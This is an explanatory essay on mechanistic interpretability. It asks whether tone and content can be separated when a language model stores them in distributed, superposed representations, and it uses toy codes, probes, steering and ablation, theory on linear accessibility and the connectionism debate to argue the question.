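# Why distributed, superposed representations need not make tone inseparable from content in neural networks

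## Neurons, directions and three meanings of "inseparable"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which properties of the text these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. One such property is emotional tone, which can be cheerful, furious or flat for the same fact. Tone typically involves many of a network's neurons, and the same neurons also respond to what the text is about. Whether this overlap makes it impossible to remove or change the tone inside a network without disturbing the content, as many readers conclude, depends on which of three meanings of "inseparable" they have in mind.

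### From tokens to activation vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this path the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear function of the list as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. At any depth, the list is the sum of the starting numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

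Some layers also bring in information from other tokens, so a token's list can hold more than that token's meaning. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that models gather the positive or negative sentiment of a passage at commas, full stops and names, which have no sentiment of their own.

The list of numbers for one token at one layer is its activation vector. Just as two numbers fix a point on a plane, 4,000 numbers fix a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, where lengths, angles and directions work much as they do in two dimensions.

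A neuron, loosely, is one position in the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more strictly, for positions that the architecture makes special, usually because a non-linear function acts on each position separately. The residual stream has no special positions. If you rotated the whole space and rotated the weights of every layer to match, the model would behave identically. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary, so it means little that a feature (a property of the input that the network represents, such as "about cats" or "happy") involves many positions of the residual stream. Tigges and colleagues expected their sentiment directions to involve many coordinates for this reason, and they did.

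### Concepts as directions

Researchers once hoped to find one neuron per concept, and they briefly seemed to have found one for sentiment. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) describes a 2017 study that reported a "sentiment neuron" in an older kind of network, and a later analysis suggesting that emotional content is spread across many neurons. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites one in an image classifier that responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

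Solinsky and Pakhomov trace such neurons to a basic fact of algebra. Suppose a network has three neurons and uses the first for "noun", the second for "singular" and the third for "animal", so that "noun" on its own is (1, 0, 0). If no non-linear function intervenes, an engineer can convert this network into one that gives the same outputs but stores "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" as (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" as (6, −2.5, 1). Every neuron now helps represent every concept, so the concepts no longer line up with the axes, but they are as distinct as before.

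This is why researchers look for directions. A direction specifies how active each neuron is relative to the others. In what Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a linear representation, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

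Not every feature behaves this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also note that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the problems in one test of such analogies but under 30% in a larger one. They advise asking about one feature in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. Whether tone behaves this way also has to be measured.

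A feature can be read off a direction with a single projection. In a layer with two neurons, for example, joy might move the activation vector along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For a token at (2, 1), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. For a token at (1, −2), it is 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1. The first token scores as joyful and the second does not, and both neurons contribute to each score.

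Three tools rest on this operation:

- A linear probe is a classifier that projects the activation vector onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers fit the direction to labelled examples.
- Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs. Adding three times (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), and the joy score rises from 2 to 5.
- Directional ablation subtracts the part of the vector that lies along a direction. Here that part is (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a joy score of zero.

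For an activation vector **h** and a direction **v** of length 1, the projection is **h** · **v**, steering gives **h** + α**v**, and ablation gives **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**. The example uses the same direction for all three operations, but a feature has two directions, which can differ. The representation vector is the direction in which the feature moves the activation vector when active, and the probe vector is the direction onto which one projects the activation vector to read the feature.

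Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with twelve stories on each of a hundred topics for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activation vectors over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions to get that emotion's vector. Because every emotion has stories on many topics, the topic should largely cancel out. Some influence from matters unrelated to emotion remained, and they reduced it by removing the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

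### Distributed representation and superposition

In a distributed representation, each feature involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term mixes up several things, and explains them using the example of on-or-off neurons representing coloured shapes.

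In the scheme Olah calls composition, one neuron represents green, another represents square, and a green square activates both. A much denser scheme gives each of sixteen coloured shapes its own pattern over four neurons, just as four binary digits can label sixteen objects. This uses fewer neurons, but in general no linear probe can pick out "green" from it. In an intermediate scheme, colours share neurons with one another, and so do shapes. For example, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Single neurons are ambiguous in this scheme, but colour and shape still have directions. Olah describes a fourth case as trivial because it is an ordinary representation seen from rotated axes, like the three-neuron example above. All four can be called "distributed", but they differ greatly in what a probe can recover.

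In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, using directions that are not all at right angles. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number that are nearly so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when features occurred often, but stored more when they occurred rarely. Storing more caused some interference, which is the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another.

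Tone is distributed in at least one well-studied model. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by how well each neuron's response alone distinguished one emotion from all the others. Across six basic emotions, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer passed a demanding threshold, with 98% passing for sadness and 48% for fear. If nearly every neuron in a layer carries information about sadness, hardly any can carry information about subject matter alone.

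### Tone and content

Tone here means the emotional colouring of a text or of a model's reply, such as joy, anger or calm. Content is what the text says or concludes apart from its tone, including the steps and results of reasoning. "The total comes to 42 euros" is calm, "Wonderful, the total comes to 42 euros!" is joyful, and "The total comes to 42 bloody euros" is angry, but all three give the same total.

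In other sentences, tone and content are harder to separate. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) surveys attempts to rewrite texts in a new style while keeping the content, and places emotion at the border between what people say and how they say it. One of its examples pairs an angry sentence, "This soul-crushing drudgery plagues him", with a joyful one, "This fulfilling job motivates him". The two sentences differ both in tone and in what they claim about the job. Changing "awesome pizza" to "awful pizza" raises the same difficulty.

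*What is wrong with style transfer for texts?* (2018) proposes a strict criterion under which style is independent of meaning only if any meaningful information can appear in any style. The example of the bill for 42 euros comes close to meeting it, and the pizza example fails. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on what share of the words carries both style and content. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) points out that some rewriting systems rest on the assumption that a token carries style or content but never both. The word "drudgery" is a counterexample because it carries both.

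A word can convey both tone and content even if a network represents the two separately. "Drudgery" might activate one feature for a bitter tone and another for dull work. *Decomposing Textual Information For Style Transfer* (Yamshchikov, 2019) grants that style and content are deeply fused in language, but reports that some networks' internal representations keep them apart, to a degree that depends on the architecture. Such words do complicate experiments. If a researcher makes a reply angrier and its claims change too, part of the change may come from English rather than from the network, so texts like the bill make better test material than restaurant reviews.

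### Three claims in one word

The first meaning of "tone is inseparable from content" is that the two share neurons. To test this, a researcher varies the tone while holding the subject fixed, then varies the subject while holding the tone fixed, and counts the neurons that respond both times. Neuroscientists call such neurons mixed, and they also check how these neurons combine the two variables. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, a study of brain recordings, fits each neuron's firing rate as a sum of separate contributions from two variables, then tests whether the fit needs an extra term for their combination. A shared neuron whose fit needs no extra term simply adds the two contributions.

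Non-linear entanglement is a stronger claim that, even from the whole activation vector, tone can be read only by a non-linear function that combines it with content. For example, a network's only trace of joy might be a number that goes up when a text about cats is joyful and down when a text about taxes is joyful. Anyone using that number to tell whether a text is joyful would have to know its subject first. The opposite is linear separability, in which one fixed probe vector reads the tone correctly whatever the other features are.

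The usual test is to train a linear probe on joyful and angry texts about cats and try it on texts about taxes. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category in the human brain* applies the same logic to brain scans and treats a marked drop in accuracy on the new pair of conditions as a possible sign of non-linear mixing. The drop isn't conclusive, because a probe trained only on texts about cats may rely on words like "purring" that don't carry over to taxes. It would be stronger evidence if a linear probe trained on many subjects at once still failed where a non-linear one succeeded.

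Tone and content are functionally coupled if later computation uses the tone to decide the content. They can be coupled in this way even when a linear probe separates them perfectly, and no probe can detect the coupling. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which probes can show, from its use, which takes an intervention to show. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in the small language model Pythia-70m affect the form of the verb when researchers alter them.

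The test for coupling is therefore to steer or ablate the tone and see whether the answer changes. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged, and they are coupled if it does not. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) warns that an edit confined to the emotional part of one layer can still spread into non-emotional representations in later layers. A changed answer is not always evidence of coupling, because a large enough edit in any direction will disrupt a model. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, therefore compared removing emotion directions with removing random ones, scaled to change the activation vectors by a similar amount.

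Sharing neurons does not by itself make two features non-linearly entangled or functionally coupled. The short geometric proof is part of the case for separability.

People's answers to these questions lead to three positions. The first is that superposition binds tone to content, because features that share neurons inevitably interfere with one another. The second is that tone can be spread over many neurons and still be separable, with its own direction that a fixed probe can read. The third is that tone is geometrically separable from content but coupled to it in use, because later layers use tone to work out what the reply will say.

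## The case that superposition binds tone to content

If superposition binds tone to content, nobody can take the anger out of a network's activation vector without changing the rest. The four arguments for this position concern interference between features, codes that give each combination of features its own pattern, the way a small network stores facts, and the texts networks learn from.

### Interference in a pentagon

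The simplest example of the problem is a toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained to represent five features with two numbers. Each feature is a number that is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. When the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

The features in the experiment have no meaning, but suppose they stand for "joyful", "about cats", "about taxes", "about football" and "about music", in that order around the pentagon. The network measures joy by projecting the activation vector onto the joy direction. For directions of length 1, the projection of one onto another is the cosine of the angle between them. A joyful text with no other active feature scores 1. Calm texts about cats or music score cos 72° = 0.31, although they contain no joy. Calm texts about taxes or football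 score cos 144° = −0.81.

The network filters out these false signals by adding a constant, called a bias, to each reading and then applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A bias of −0.31 brings the false signal from cats down to 0 and the one from taxes to −1.12, which the ReLU turns into 0. The bias also lowers the reading for real joy from 1 to 0.69, but the network can make up for this by using longer directions. Any feature active alone at full strength then comes out right, though a weak one comes out too weak.

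The filter fails when certain features are active together. The table shows the joy reading for several texts, rescaled so that joy alone gives 1.

| Active features | Projection onto joy | After bias, ReLU and rescaling | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats and music | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Joy and taxes | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 1 |

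A calm text about cats and music comes out as fairly joyful, and a joyful text about taxes as not joyful at all. The directions for cats and music add up to exactly 0.62 times the direction for joy, so a calm text about both has the same activation vector as a fairly joyful text about neither. No function of that vector, linear or non-linear, can tell the two texts apart.

Editing has the same problem, because removing the tone also damages the content. Ablating the joy direction flattens the plane into a line. The readings for cats and music keep 90% of their size, but those for taxes and football keep only 35%. Cats and taxes also end up pointing the same way along the line, so a strong signal for taxes looks like a weaker one for cats.

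Whether this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 2% of texts. If each is active in half of the texts, that rises to 81%. This is why the network stores all five only when they are rare. Elhage and colleagues note that without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions is never beneficial.

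Defenders of the binding view can argue that many features should be active at any token, unlike in the case where features are rare. A sentence has a subject, a grammatical structure, a language, a speaker and a degree of formality all at once, and it nearly always has some tone. The false signals from these features could add up.

The toy model also gives some reasons for doubt. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it, so a network might also leave more room for something as common as tone. In larger toy models, features formed small groups, and the groups were at right angles to one another, so features in different groups did not interfere. Where the filter works, it reads joy with one fixed direction and one threshold, whatever the text is about, which is the opposite of non-linear entanglement. A real layer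 has thousands of dimensions. Mathematicians have bounds on how many features a linear reading can handle in that many dimensions, and researchers can measure the side effects in real models.

### A separate pattern for every combination

Joy has a direction in the pentagon, but it may not have one in a dense code, such as the one that fits sixteen coloured shapes into four neurons. Olah took that code from Thorpe, who devised it and several others in 1989 to compare coding schemes in neuroscience.

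Suppose four neurons represent a green circle as 0011, a green square as 1100, a red circle as 1010 and a red square as 0101. A linear probe for green gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weights of the active ones. Each neuron is active for exactly one of the green shapes and exactly one of the red shapes, so the two green scores have the same total as the two red scores, whatever the weights are. The green shapes therefore can't both score above a threshold while the red shapes both score below it, so no linear probe can separate green from red.

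This is usually the case when the patterns are arbitrary. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the sixteen patterns to be the green ones, and a linear probe can single out the chosen four in only 88 of them. A non-linear function can always single them out, because it can look up each pattern in a list. If a network stored tone and content the way this code stores colour and shape, they would be non-linearly entangled in the full sense.

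Density alone doesn't produce this result, however. A code that uses the first two neurons for colour and the last two for shape also packs sixteen coloured shapes into four neurons, but a linear probe can read every colour and every shape from it. The argument holds only if patterns are assigned without regard to what the coloured shapes have in common, such as the colour shared by a green circle and a green square.

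Olah treats the dense code as superposition taken to its limit, and argues that superposition competes with composition because both use the same limited set of patterns. A set of *m* on-or-off neurons has 2^*m* patterns, and *n* features that can occur in any combination need 2^*n* of them, so *m* neurons can represent at most *m* such features. If the features never occur together, the same neurons can represent 2^*m* of them. For example, four neurons can represent four features that combine freely or sixteen that never occur together.

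Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 emotions and 100 topics for their stories, which gives 17,100 combinations of emotion and topic. A code with one neuron per combination needs 17,100 neurons, a code with one neuron per emotion and one per topic needs 271, and a dense code needs 15.

If the patterns for joyful texts on cats and joyful texts on taxes have nothing systematic in common, what the network learns about the first does not carry over to the second. Olah links this kind of generalisation to composition. A language model that can write cheerfully about a subject that rarely appeared in cheerful training texts probably composes tone and subject, at least in part. A network can also mix composition with superposition. When only a few features are active at a time, many possible combinations never occur, and the network can use the patterns left free to store further features in superposition.

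Thorpe's examples also suggest that a successful probe does not prove composition. In his simplest code, every coloured shape has its own neuron. A linear probe can detect red by adding up the activations of the neurons for all the red shapes, yet Olah doubts that such a network has a "red" feature. A probe for joy might likewise add up separate features for joyful texts about cats, joyful texts about taxes and so on. Tone would still be linearly separable, but the network might never use it as a single feature.

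### Sixteen facts in one small network

In the 1990s, philosophers had a similar argument about beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Cats have fins" (false). The network had sixteen input neurons, four hidden neurons and one output neuron. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs".

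In older models of memory, each statement had its own node, so adding a statement meant adding a node. In these networks, the extra statement had no place of its own. The two networks differed in many connection strengths, and every connection helped to store many statements. Ramsey and colleagues therefore argued that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement played a part in a particular answer. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can lose one and keep the others, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs do not exist.

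The same reasoning applies to tone. If no part of a network is the part for anger, there is nothing to remove.

One reply, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, is that the discrete parts exist in the activity of the neurons rather than in the connections. "Dogs have fur" sets the four hidden neurons of the first network to 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each statement has its own point in this four-dimensional space. The philosopher Andy Clark seems to have held a similar view. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) reads much of the book as treating the activation values of the hidden neurons as the network's representations. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) also holds that a network's numerical variables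 have meaning, but a finer-grained one than everyday concepts.

Ramsey and colleagues answered that activation patterns don't last. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it, whereas a pattern disappears with the next input, and a network has only one pattern at a time. This answer is good for beliefs but weak for tone, because the anger of a sentence only has to be present while the network processes the sentence. A single pattern can also carry several features at once if it is a sum of directions.

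NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English, shows that a distinction can involve every hidden neuron and still be clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it had no neuron for vowels or for consonants, but each category produced a characteristic pattern across all the hidden neurons.

Another of Smolensky's examples supports the binding view. As Stich describes it, a network that represents scenes involving coffee has no single pattern for coffee, because each version includes some of its context. Anger might similarly have one pattern in a text about taxes and another in a text about cats. A fixed probe for anger would then work only to the extent that the patterns share a component.

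Clark also proposed a test that does not require a separate part for each belief. As Stich reports in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark counts a belief as a cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it. Ablation experiments follow the same logic. Stich objects that the test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. A detective may infer from the fact that the train wasn't running that the butler is lying, but would otherwise have inferred it from the fact that the hotel was closed. The belief about the train caused the conclusion, even though the detective would have reached it without that belief. Similarly, if a model still refuses an angry and dangerous request after researchers remove the anger, the anger may nonetheless have caused the original refusal.

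The original argument also has a gap. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) accepts that such networks have no separate part for each statement but argues that a stored statement can still have effects of its own. The gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct effect on the body, even if the chemical structure that makes it up is not a distinct unit in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a researcher can add or delete one item even though its storage is distributed. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that discovering a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their case, and they left their critics to find one. A tone direction that researchers can read and remove on its own would be such a code.

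### When tone and content never come apart

The remaining argument is that tone and content may never appear separately in the training data, because writers express tone through the same words that carry the content. Elhage and colleagues note that many real features are correlated, and tone and content often are too. Condolences, for example, are rarely cheerful.

In the extreme case, tone and content cannot be separated even in principle. Suppose a network adds *t* times a tone direction **v** to *c* times a content direction **w**, and that *t* and *c* are equal in every text. The activation vector is then always *t*(**v** + **w**), so the data determine the sum of the two directions but not how to divide it. A researcher can't fit separate probes for tone and content, because both have the same labels, and training does not favor representing them separately.

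Real language is less extreme. The bill for 42 euros can be calm, joyful or angry, and a few such exceptions are enough to tell the two directions apart. But balanced data are hard to make. In Sofroniew and colleagues' stories, the topics should cancel out, but the events may not. A joyful story about taxes may well involve a refund, and an angry one an audit. If nearly all the joyful stories include good news, the emotion vector for joy will partly encode good news.

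### What each argument has to assume

Each of these arguments requires more than shared neurons. The argument from interference requires many features to be active at once, along directions that overlap enough for the false signals to add up. The argument from dense codes requires the network to give each combination of tone and content its own arbitrary pattern. The argument of Ramsey and colleagues, applied to tone, also requires activation vectors that are dense in this way, since a network can use the same connections for everything and still keep tone and content separate in its activity. The argument from the data requires tone and content to occur together always, or so often that the exceptions don't affect training.

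## The case that tone can be spread over many neurons and still be separable

A network can mix tone and content in every neuron while a single projection still recovers the tone exactly. It can also confine all information about tone to one neuron in a form that no linear probe can read. Two small codes, one with four neurons and one with two, prove this.

### Every neuron mixed, tone intact

Let *t* be the tone of a text, positive for joyful and negative for angry, and let *c* be its content, positive for cats and negative for taxes. A layer of four neurons stores both as

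**x** = *t* **u** + *c* **v**, with **u** = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and **v** = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2.

Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. The first and third neurons have activation (*t* + *c*)/2, and the second and fourth have (*t* − *c*)/2. Every neuron responds as strongly to content as to tone, and no single neuron's activation is enough to separate the two. For example, the first neuron's activation is 2 both when *t* = 3 and *c* = 1 and when *t* = 1 and *c* = 3.

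Projecting onto **u** means adding up the four neurons' activations and halving the result. For *t* = 3 and *c* = 1, the activation vector is (2, 1, 2, 1) and the projection is 3, which is the tone. If *c* changes to −5, the vector becomes (−1, 4, −1, 4). All four activations have changed, but the projection is still 3.

Tone can also be edited without changing content. Ablating **u** from (2, 1, 2, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), whose projection onto **v** is still the correct content, 1. Adding 2**u** instead raises the tone from 3 to 5 and leaves the content at 1.

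The same four neurons have room for two more features, along (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, because all four directions are at right angles to one another. Such a set of plus and minus signs exists whenever the number of neurons is a power of two, so a layer of 4,096 neurons can hold 4,096 features, each spread evenly over every neuron, without interference. Sadness could therefore be perfectly separable even though Reichman and colleagues found that 98% of the neurons in a layer of Llama carry information about it.

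The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cautions that neurons responding to several unrelated concepts are not proof of superposition. Superposition can cause this, but so can features that are at right angles to each other and don't line up with the neurons. Such neurons are common. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them.

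The post also gives a reason why mixing two features might be useful to a network. The product *xy* equals ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, so a small network can multiply two numbers using neurons that respond to their sum and their difference, the same mixtures as in the four-neuron layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines superposition by the directions of features rather than by what single neurons respond to.

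### One neuron with tone in it, and no probe that can read it

Now let *t* and *c* each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. One neuron holds *c*, and the other holds the product *t* × *c*.

| Text | Tone *t* | First neuron: *c* | Second neuron: *t* × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful, about cats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joyful, about taxes | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Angry, about cats | −1 | 1 | −1 |
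| Angry, about taxes | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Whatever weights a linear probe gives the two neurons, the scores of the two joyful texts add up to zero, and so do the scores of the two angry texts. The threshold would have to be negative for both joyful texts to score above it, but zero or more for both angry texts to score at or below it, so no linear probe can get all four right. The best ones get three right, and a least-squares fit gives both neurons a weight of zero because neither is correlated with tone. However, multiplying the two neurons' values always gives the tone, since *c* × *t* × *c* = *t*.

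This is non-linear entanglement with almost no distribution. The first neuron responds only to content, and the second supplies all the information about tone that the first lacks. A researcher who averaged each neuron's response over subjects would conclude that neither responds to tone.

Steering fails too, because adding 2 to the second neuron turns the angry text about cats into the joyful one but turns the joyful text about taxes into the angry one.

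### Directions that are not at right angles

In the four-neuron layer, the directions for tone and content were at right angles, but not all features in superposition can have such directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example in which two features, "cat" and "happy", can be read separately even though their representation vectors are only 60° apart. Each feature has a probe vector that differs from its representation vector. The table gives the four inner products.

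| | "Happy" representation (1, 0) | "Cat" representation (1/2, √3/2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Happy" probe (1, −1/√3) | 1 × 1 − 1/√3 × 0 = 1 | 1 × 1/2 − 1/√3 × √3/2 = 0 |
| "Cat" probe (0, 2/√3) | 0 × 1 + 2/√3 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1/2 + 2/√3 × √3/2 = 1 |

Each probe responds fully to its own feature and not at all to the other. For a text with "cat" at 1 and "happy" at 2, the activation vector is (2.5, 0.87), and the probes return exactly 1 and 2. Projecting onto the "happy" representation vector instead would give a happiness of 2.5 for this text and 0.5 for a calm text about cats.

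To separate features, each feature's probe vector must be at right angles to the *representation* vectors of the other features, but not necessarily to their probe vectors. In this example, the two probes are 120° apart. The representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to one another either. The difference between probe and representation vectors also matters for steering. Adding the "happy" representation vector raises happiness by 1 and leaves "cat" unchanged, whereas adding the "happy" probe vector lowers the reading for "cat" by 2/3.

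A large overlap between two representation vectors is weak evidence that the features are inseparable. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case. They start with directions that are nearly at right angles, then add one long vector to every representation vector and another, nearly at right angles to the first, to every probe. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, any two representation vectors end up about 26° apart, and each feature's probe is about 84° from its own representation vector. With enough neurons, the probes still read the features accurately, because the added vectors contribute almost nothing to the inner products between probes and representation vectors.

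Separating features this way requires longer probes, which amplify noise in the activation vector. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation or probe vector may be much longer than 1, each probe has to point roughly the same way as its own representation vector, and different features have to be roughly at right angles. With representation vectors of length 1 that are 60° apart, the probes have a length of 1.15. At 10° apart, they would need a length of 5.8, so tone would be separable in theory but hard to read reliably.

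With more features than dimensions, as in the pentagon, no set of probes can remove all the interference. But separating tone from content only requires a good probe for tone. A probe that is unaffected by every other feature exists as long as the vector for tone is not a weighted sum of the other features' vectors. For example, a layer of 4,096 neurons could represent a million features in 4,095 dimensions, with interference among them, and reserve the last dimension for a tone such as joy. Training is not guaranteed to produce this arrangement, though the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did give more room to features that occurred more often.

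### Storing features and reading them

Researchers often treat it as one claim that a network stores features linearly and that linear probes can read them. Garg and colleagues separate the two:

- *Linear representation* is the familiar sum of directions, *z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₂**a**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**a**ₘ, where *z*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* and **a**ᵢ is its representation vector.
- *Linear accessibility* means that every feature also has a probe vector **b**ᵢ, and that projecting the activation vector onto **b**ᵢ gives *z*ᵢ to within a small tolerance ε for every text.

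If a feature is linearly represented, a researcher can steer the model by adding the feature's representation vector. If it is also linearly accessible, which for tone amounts to being linearly separable, a probe can read it, and so can a neuron in the next layer, because the neuron computes a projection before it applies its non-linear function.

Suppose a layer stores *m* features, of which at most *k* are active in any one text. If any method of decoding is allowed, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) neurons are enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals that are mostly zeros from few measurements. The decoder picks the list of feature values whose absolute values have the smallest sum, out of all the lists that would produce the observed activation vector. This procedure is non-linear and works out all the features together. If it were the only way to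 find out whether a text was joyful, tone would be entangled with content.

Linear probes need many more neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that about *k*² log *m* are enough and at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary, so the true requirement can't be much lower than the first figure.

With *k* features active, up to *k* false signals can push a reading in the same direction, so each has to stay below ε/*k* to keep their total below ε. Random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have inner products of around 1/√*d*. Making all of them smaller than ε/*k* therefore takes a number of dimensions proportional to (*k*/ε)², multiplied by log *m* because the limit has to hold for every pair of the *m* features.

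Choosing the directions more carefully would hardly help. If there are too few neurons, every large group of features includes a pair in which one shifts the reading of the other by more than ε/*k*. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2*k* others that each shift its reading by more than ε/*k*. At least *k* of them shift it the same way, so a text in which those *k* are active produces an error larger than ε.

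The same lower limit applies to features that are either present or absent, where a probe's reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The limit still applies if each probe is given a bias and a ReLU.

### When many features are active

Under both formulas, the number of features *m* can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if the number of active features *k* is fixed. But *k*² log *m* grows faster with *k* than *k* log(*m*/*k*) does. With a million features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the first by 100 and the second by 8.

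The view that superposition binds tone to content has some support. A layer can have enough neurons for a non-linear decoder to recover every feature exactly, but too few for linear probes to do so. In that range, features can have their own directions and still be entangled because too many are active at once. If a typical token activates hundreds of features, a real model could be in that range. The model might even use such features itself, because transformers can carry out some non-linear decoding methods step by step, as Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*.

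But the *k*² bound is for the worst case. It requires every probe to work for every combination of *k* features, including the one in which all the false signals have the same sign. Vompa calculates what happens for a given combination when the directions are random. The false signals then have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of *k* instead of with *k*, and about *k* log *m* neurons are enough with high probability.

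The difference is large. For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 153 neurons per active feature. A layer of 22,000 neurons could handle about 140 active features, whereas the random construction that Garg and colleagues use for their guarantee needs that many neurons for only 10. Vompa also simulated networks with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, and the failure rates were close to the predicted ones when failures were rare.

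Vompa's calculation assumes that which features are active is unrelated to how their directions are arranged. In trained networks the two are often related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of text. When the compression was strong, or when training penalised large weights, words that tend to occur together ended up with similar directions. The presence of "December" then raised the reading for "Christmas", which was usually correct because the two words tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues call features linearly superposed when they overlap with others but a linear decoder can still recover them to within a set tolerance. They too therefore treat superposition as separate from the need for non-linear decoding.

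This kind of help has a drawback for tone. A network that has learned that condolences are sad may read some sadness into every condolence, including the rare cheerful one. Its average accuracy would be high, but it would misread the unusual combinations, which are the ones that show whether tone is separable. Vompa makes a similar point about "Christmas in July".

Shi and colleagues describe a case in which a decoder with a ReLU does well on average but fails in the worst case. Two features share a single dimension, where one pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. A linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. A decoder with a ReLU can read upward movements as one feature and downward movements as the other, and it fails only when both are active. Its average score approaches perfect as the features become rarer, although it is not guaranteed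 to work for every combination. Such a decoder still reads tone by projecting onto one fixed direction, whatever the text is about, so its success does not mean that tone is entangled with content.

### What neurons in monkeys do

The mathematics alone doesn't show which of the possible kinds of code a particular network uses. Neuroscientists faced the same problem with the brain, and one of the tests they developed for it can also be used on language models.

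Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, respond to more than one variable. This mixed selectivity can be linear, as in the neurons that hold (*t* + *c*)/2, or non-linear, as in the neuron that holds *t* × *c*.

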